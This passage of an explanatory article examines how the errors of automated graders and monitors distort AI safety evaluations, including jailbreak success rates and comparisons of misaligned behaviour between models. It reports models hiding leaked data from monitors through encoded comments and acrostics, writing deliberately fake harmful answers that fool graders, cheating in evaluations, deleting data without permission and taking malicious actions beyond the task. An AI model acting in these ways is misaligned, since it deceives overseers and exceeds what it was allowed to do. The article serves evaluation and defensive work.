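Suppose a grader flags none of 1,000 outputs. If its long-run flagged rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)^1,000, which is 5% when f is about 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flagged rate is below 0.3%. The true rate of harm could be higher, because the grader flags only the harm it catches. Ignoring false alarms,

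upper limit on true harm = upper limit on flagged rate / sensitivity

| Sensitivity | Limit after 1,000 outputs with no flags | Unflagged outputs needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 30,000 |

If the grader never catches a certain kind of harm, no number of unflagged outputs limits how common that kind is.

False alarms can only add flags, so ignoring them makes these limits cautious. However, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs should produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. An evaluator who expected that error rate but saw no false alarms should check whether the grader ran properly and whether it behaves differently on the new outputs.

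The evaluator can't get a useful estimate of the grader's sensitivity from the same 1,000 outputs. The grader flagged none of them, so any harmful output that people find there is a miss, and the estimate is zero. The estimate has to come from other outputs, such as an older model's or examples written for the purpose, and it has its own uncertainty. In the two-phase audit described earlier, the grader's sensitivity was between roughly 30% and 80%. To allow for both uncertainties, the evaluator can divide a stricter limit of 0.37% on the flagged rate by the low end of that range, which gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the true rate of harm. If people instead read 300 of the 1,000 outputs, chosen at random, and found nothing harmful, the upper limit would be 1%, with no assumption about the grader. The reading would take ten hours at two minutes per output.

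Sensitivity can also mislead when many of the test cases are requests the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested classifiers that check users' requests, using 647 harmful requests written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. All four text classifiers flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, but they missed most of the requests that the model would answer. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and a classifier catches 90% of those and 40% of the rest. The classifier's overall sensitivity is 80%, but it catches only 40% of the requests that could lead to a harmful answer.

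### Showing that an attack works

A grader's false alarms can make an attack look successful against a model that never complies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two graders with the majority label of three experts. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful outputs, but a prompted GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, while a keyword-based grader wrongly flagged 53.2%. The published figures imply that about 38% of the outputs were harmful. GPT-4 would have flagged 36% of all outputs as harmful, and the keyword grader 66%.

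When an evaluation is used to show that an attack works, missed harm matters less, because it only makes the attack look weaker. If someone with the right expertise reads the flagged outputs and confirms that several are harmful, the attack has worked at least sometimes. A claim about how often it works needs a rate corrected for the grader's errors, and counting an attempt as successful if any of many sampled outputs is flagged can greatly inflate the rate.

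Some evaluators use a panel of graders to remove false alarms. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five prompted judges from different model families reviewed 6,840 attempts, and an attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four judged it harmful. The rate at which individual judges rated attempts harmful ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, so if the study had used only one judge, the reported rate could have more than tripled depending on which one it used.

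The four-of-five rule, which counts an output as harmful only if at least four of the five graders label it harmful, is sensible for showing that attacks work but riskier for showing that a model resists them. Every harmful output that the panel doesn't count makes the model look safer. When Gemini labels an output harmless, the panel counts it as harmful only if the other four graders all label it harmful.

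### Comparing two models

When a grader's errors differ between two models, it can make equally safe models look different or rank the less safe one as safer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the false positive rate of HarmBench's classifier depended on the evaluated model. Gemini models often asked clarifying questions without providing anything harmful, and sometimes transcribed a spoken request instead of answering it. The classifier counted some of these responses as successful attacks. An evaluator who relied on the classifier alone would have rated Gemini as less safe than it was.

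Missed harm could have a similar effect in a recent comparison by OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 54,218 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for these tasks, and an automated monitor rated the turns for misaligned behaviour. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or higher, which includes deleting cloud data without permission. This is a 53% reduction, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are treated as independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

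The grader's errors are harder to rule out. The monitor judged behaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The same card reports that Astra's chains of thought are usually shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor could have produced these counts by catching 80% of Sol's cases and 37% of Astra's. Uneven detection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in counts, especially as Astra also did better in other tests, such as one where it tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. But a smaller gap in detection could still have exaggerated the improvement.

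OpenAI gives examples of such errors from separate tests of its monitors. On impossible coding tasks, a monitor raised more false alarms about Sol than about Astra because Sol's reasoning contained suspicious shortcuts that Sol later reversed. In a test where both models secretly leaked confidential figures, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. Counting flags alone would have suggested that Astra was more inclined to leak the figures.

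### Text that looks harmful but wouldn't help anyone

A grader may correctly detect that a model tried to comply, although the answer is too wrong or vague to help anyone do harm. Under the human labelling guide in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), an attempt at a harmful request counts as harmful compliance "even when it helps little". That rule makes sense for studying whether safety training prevents compliance, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often users get dangerous help.

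*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that explains how to write hate mail by recommending invisible stamps, a paper aeroplane and posting the letter to the wind. Four graders, including StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier, marked the answer harmful, but the human verdict was harmless. The researchers released 5,000 bad or nonsensical answers that most current graders wrongly flag as harmful. They also trained models to prefer such answers when an attack gets past their refusals. These graders would mostly fail to detect the benefit of that defence, because they would count the nonsensical answers as harmful.

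Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of usefulness directly by choosing questions with known answers. They made models treat a harmless subject as forbidden, for example by instructing Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics, and then used eight jailbreaks to obtain answers. They defined the cost of each jailbreak as

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

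The model originally answered 93.9% of school-level word problems correctly. Under the PAIR attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, it lost up to 91% of this accuracy, so at worst fewer than one in ten of the answers obtained were right. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, barely reduced accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models didn't consistently lose less.

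The researchers also tested existing safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and a related attack called TAP obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A grader that measured only compliance would have rated both attacks almost perfect.

The size of the tax may not carry over to dangerous requests, because a partly wrong guide to fraud may still help a criminal, while one wrong step ruins an arithmetic answer. PAIR's rewriting could also have damaged some questions, although the researchers told the attacking model to leave the original question unchanged. The study still shows that an attack's success rate is a poor measure of how useful its outputs are.

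The errors in those answers were presumably accidental. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) studied models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately flawed. These answers fooled every output-based grader tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing answers.

Papernotes' summary of the paper describes two main experiments. In one, the researchers told more than 80 models that they couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless at once, and had them choose which principle to give up before answering. Many leading models gave up honesty, but models from the same family differed widely. For example, Grok 4 often gave up honesty, while Grok 3 rarely did. In the other experiment, the researchers instructed models to write convincing but harmless fakes, removed the refusals and gave the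 rest to eight graders. The reported attack success rate rose with the general ability of the model that wrote the fakes. Llama Guard also missed a lot of real harm, which is the only reason it seemed to do best.

Both experiments encouraged faking, by listing it as an option or by asking for it, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary safety tests. Counting fakes as harmful overstates harm, which errs on the side of caution when the claim is that harm is rare but undermines a claim that an attack works. It can also make a more capable model look less safe because its fakes are more convincing.

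Panfilov and colleagues detected the fakes with linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. According to Papernotes, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. Outside evaluators usually can't use this method on commercial models because it requires access to the models' internals. A probe for dishonesty also doesn't measure whether an honest answer would be useful to a criminal.

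Evaluators can add a second grader for usefulness, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did to catch answers that only imitate harmful content. People who can recognise a correct answer need to check that grader too. For some subjects, it is easier to test the attack on harmless questions of similar difficulty whose answers are known.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

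OpenAI discloses several limits of its graders. It warns against directly comparing scores from different system cards because its graders, policies and datasets change. For its multi-turn jailbreak tests, it says scoring depends on whether an answer could meaningfully help with a harmful request. It also says it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that the evaluation was misconfigured.

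The card also reports that the monitor has only ever assigned severity 4, the highest level, by mistake or in synthetic tests of the monitor itself. This level covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model received a severity-4 flag on the 54,218 tasks, which limits each model's flagged rate to about 0.006%. If the monitor caught only 10% of real cases, the limit on true cases would be about 0.055%, or 30 of the 54,218 tasks. Synthetic tests can show that the monitor recognises some misaligned plans, but its sensitivity to real ones is harder to establish without a confirmed example.

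Even a perfect grader would support claims only about the tasks in the test. Astra made no attacks on planted targets in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but the company cautions that this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary. In a different simulation, by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra did take malicious actions outside the scope of its task, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

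Anthropic's announcement of its own models, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that an automated assessment found Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour to be low and similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the earlier model's assessment, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If that also applies to Mythos 5, it weakens the claim that misaligned behaviour is low more than the claim that the two models are similar, because a blind spot that affects both models equally could leave the comparison between them unchanged.

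Rare, serious failures are also possible when the average is low. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on).

Sometimes no grader saw the outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said that similar problems were now more likely to exist undetected. It also changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Correcting an earlier conclusion is good practice, and the case shows why evaluators should report which outputs bypassed the grader.

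*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) states that nobody had yet compared either of its two graders with human labels, and that the researchers chose their rule for counting an answer as harmful after seeing the main grader's results. Readers can therefore treat its success rates as provisional, and small differences between attacks with particular caution.

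### Reading transcripts

An evaluator who reads only the verdicts can misinterpret them even when they are correct. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, published in October 2025, the AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy violation detector in 30%. The grader could correctly record these attempts as failures, but those failures don't show that the model lacked the ability to do the task. Some agents also gave up quickly on difficult tasks or failed to use their tools as instructed.

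Passing scores need the same scrutiny. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test environment may pass without having the ability the task was meant to measure. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also uses automated transcript analysis to find cheating. These tools are graders too, so someone has to check a sample of the transcripts they review, including those they didn't flag.

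### When automated grading is worth using

The evidence for automated grading is stronger than the worst audits suggest. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six grading methods with human labels on two collections of English answers. One collection contained 330 non-refusing answers from GPT-4o mini, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The most accurate method, JADES, divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer addresses each one. It agreed with people on 95.2% of the 330 answers. The published figures imply 10 false alarms and 6 misses, so JADES would report a success rate of 23.3% when the true rate was 22.1%.

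A simpler method from JailbreakBench, in which the judge gives a single overall verdict, made about 30 false alarms and 18 misses with the same judge model, so a better procedure can reduce errors without a better model. However, all the answers came from models released in 2024 or earlier, and JADES's developers created the other collection, on which JADES was 92.3% accurate. The results are a good reason to try JADES on new outputs, but they don't show its error rates on those outputs.

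The best argument for automated grading is that it can check far more outputs than people can. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of only 10% checks 100,000 outputs, and people confirm that everything it flagged was harmless. The upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs is then about 0.03%. A perfect human reader would need about 33 hours to read 1,000 outputs, and finding nothing harmful would只 give a limit of 0.3%. The poor grader therefore gives the tighter limit, as long as its sensitivity is at least 10% for every important kind of harm. If it never catches one kind, setting a limit for that kind requires human reading or a different grader.

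Automated graders also apply the same instructions to every model, and fatigue doesn't affect their grading after a few hundred outputs. Their error rates can still differ between models, as HarmBench's false alarms on Gemini show. People are an imperfect standard too, since they disagree on borderline answers and often can't tell whether technical instructions would work.

For most evaluations, the two-phase audit is a sensible compromise, with experts checking whether technical answers would work. An evaluator with few human labels can still use a grader to find examples of harm, but should avoid publishing a precise rate.

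### What to disclose and when to validate again

A reader can judge a grader if the report gives:

- the grader's exact version, instructions and cutoff, whether "harmful" means an attempt to comply or usable help, and how far rewording the policy changes its verdicts (the proposed Judge Card has a place for this)
- the number of outputs graded, the number drawn per request, and any that the grader failed to grade or never received
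- where the human-labelled outputs came from, how the evaluator selected them, how many were harmful, and whether the labellers could see the grader's verdicts
- sensitivity and specificity for each evaluated model and each important format, language or subject, with confidence intervals
- the flagged rate next to the corrected rate, with an upper limit on true harm if there were no flags
- any changes to the grader or the definition of harm after the evaluator saw results

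An evaluator should validate the grader again when:

- the grader's version, instructions or cutoff changes
- the evaluated model is new, or its developer has trained it further, especially against the same grader
- the outputs have a new format, language or subject, or come from a new kind of attack
- the safety policy changes, even if the outputs don't
- the flagged rate changes unexpectedly, or expected false alarms disappear
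- the report makes a new kind of claim, for example that harm is rare, when earlier checks covered only false alarms
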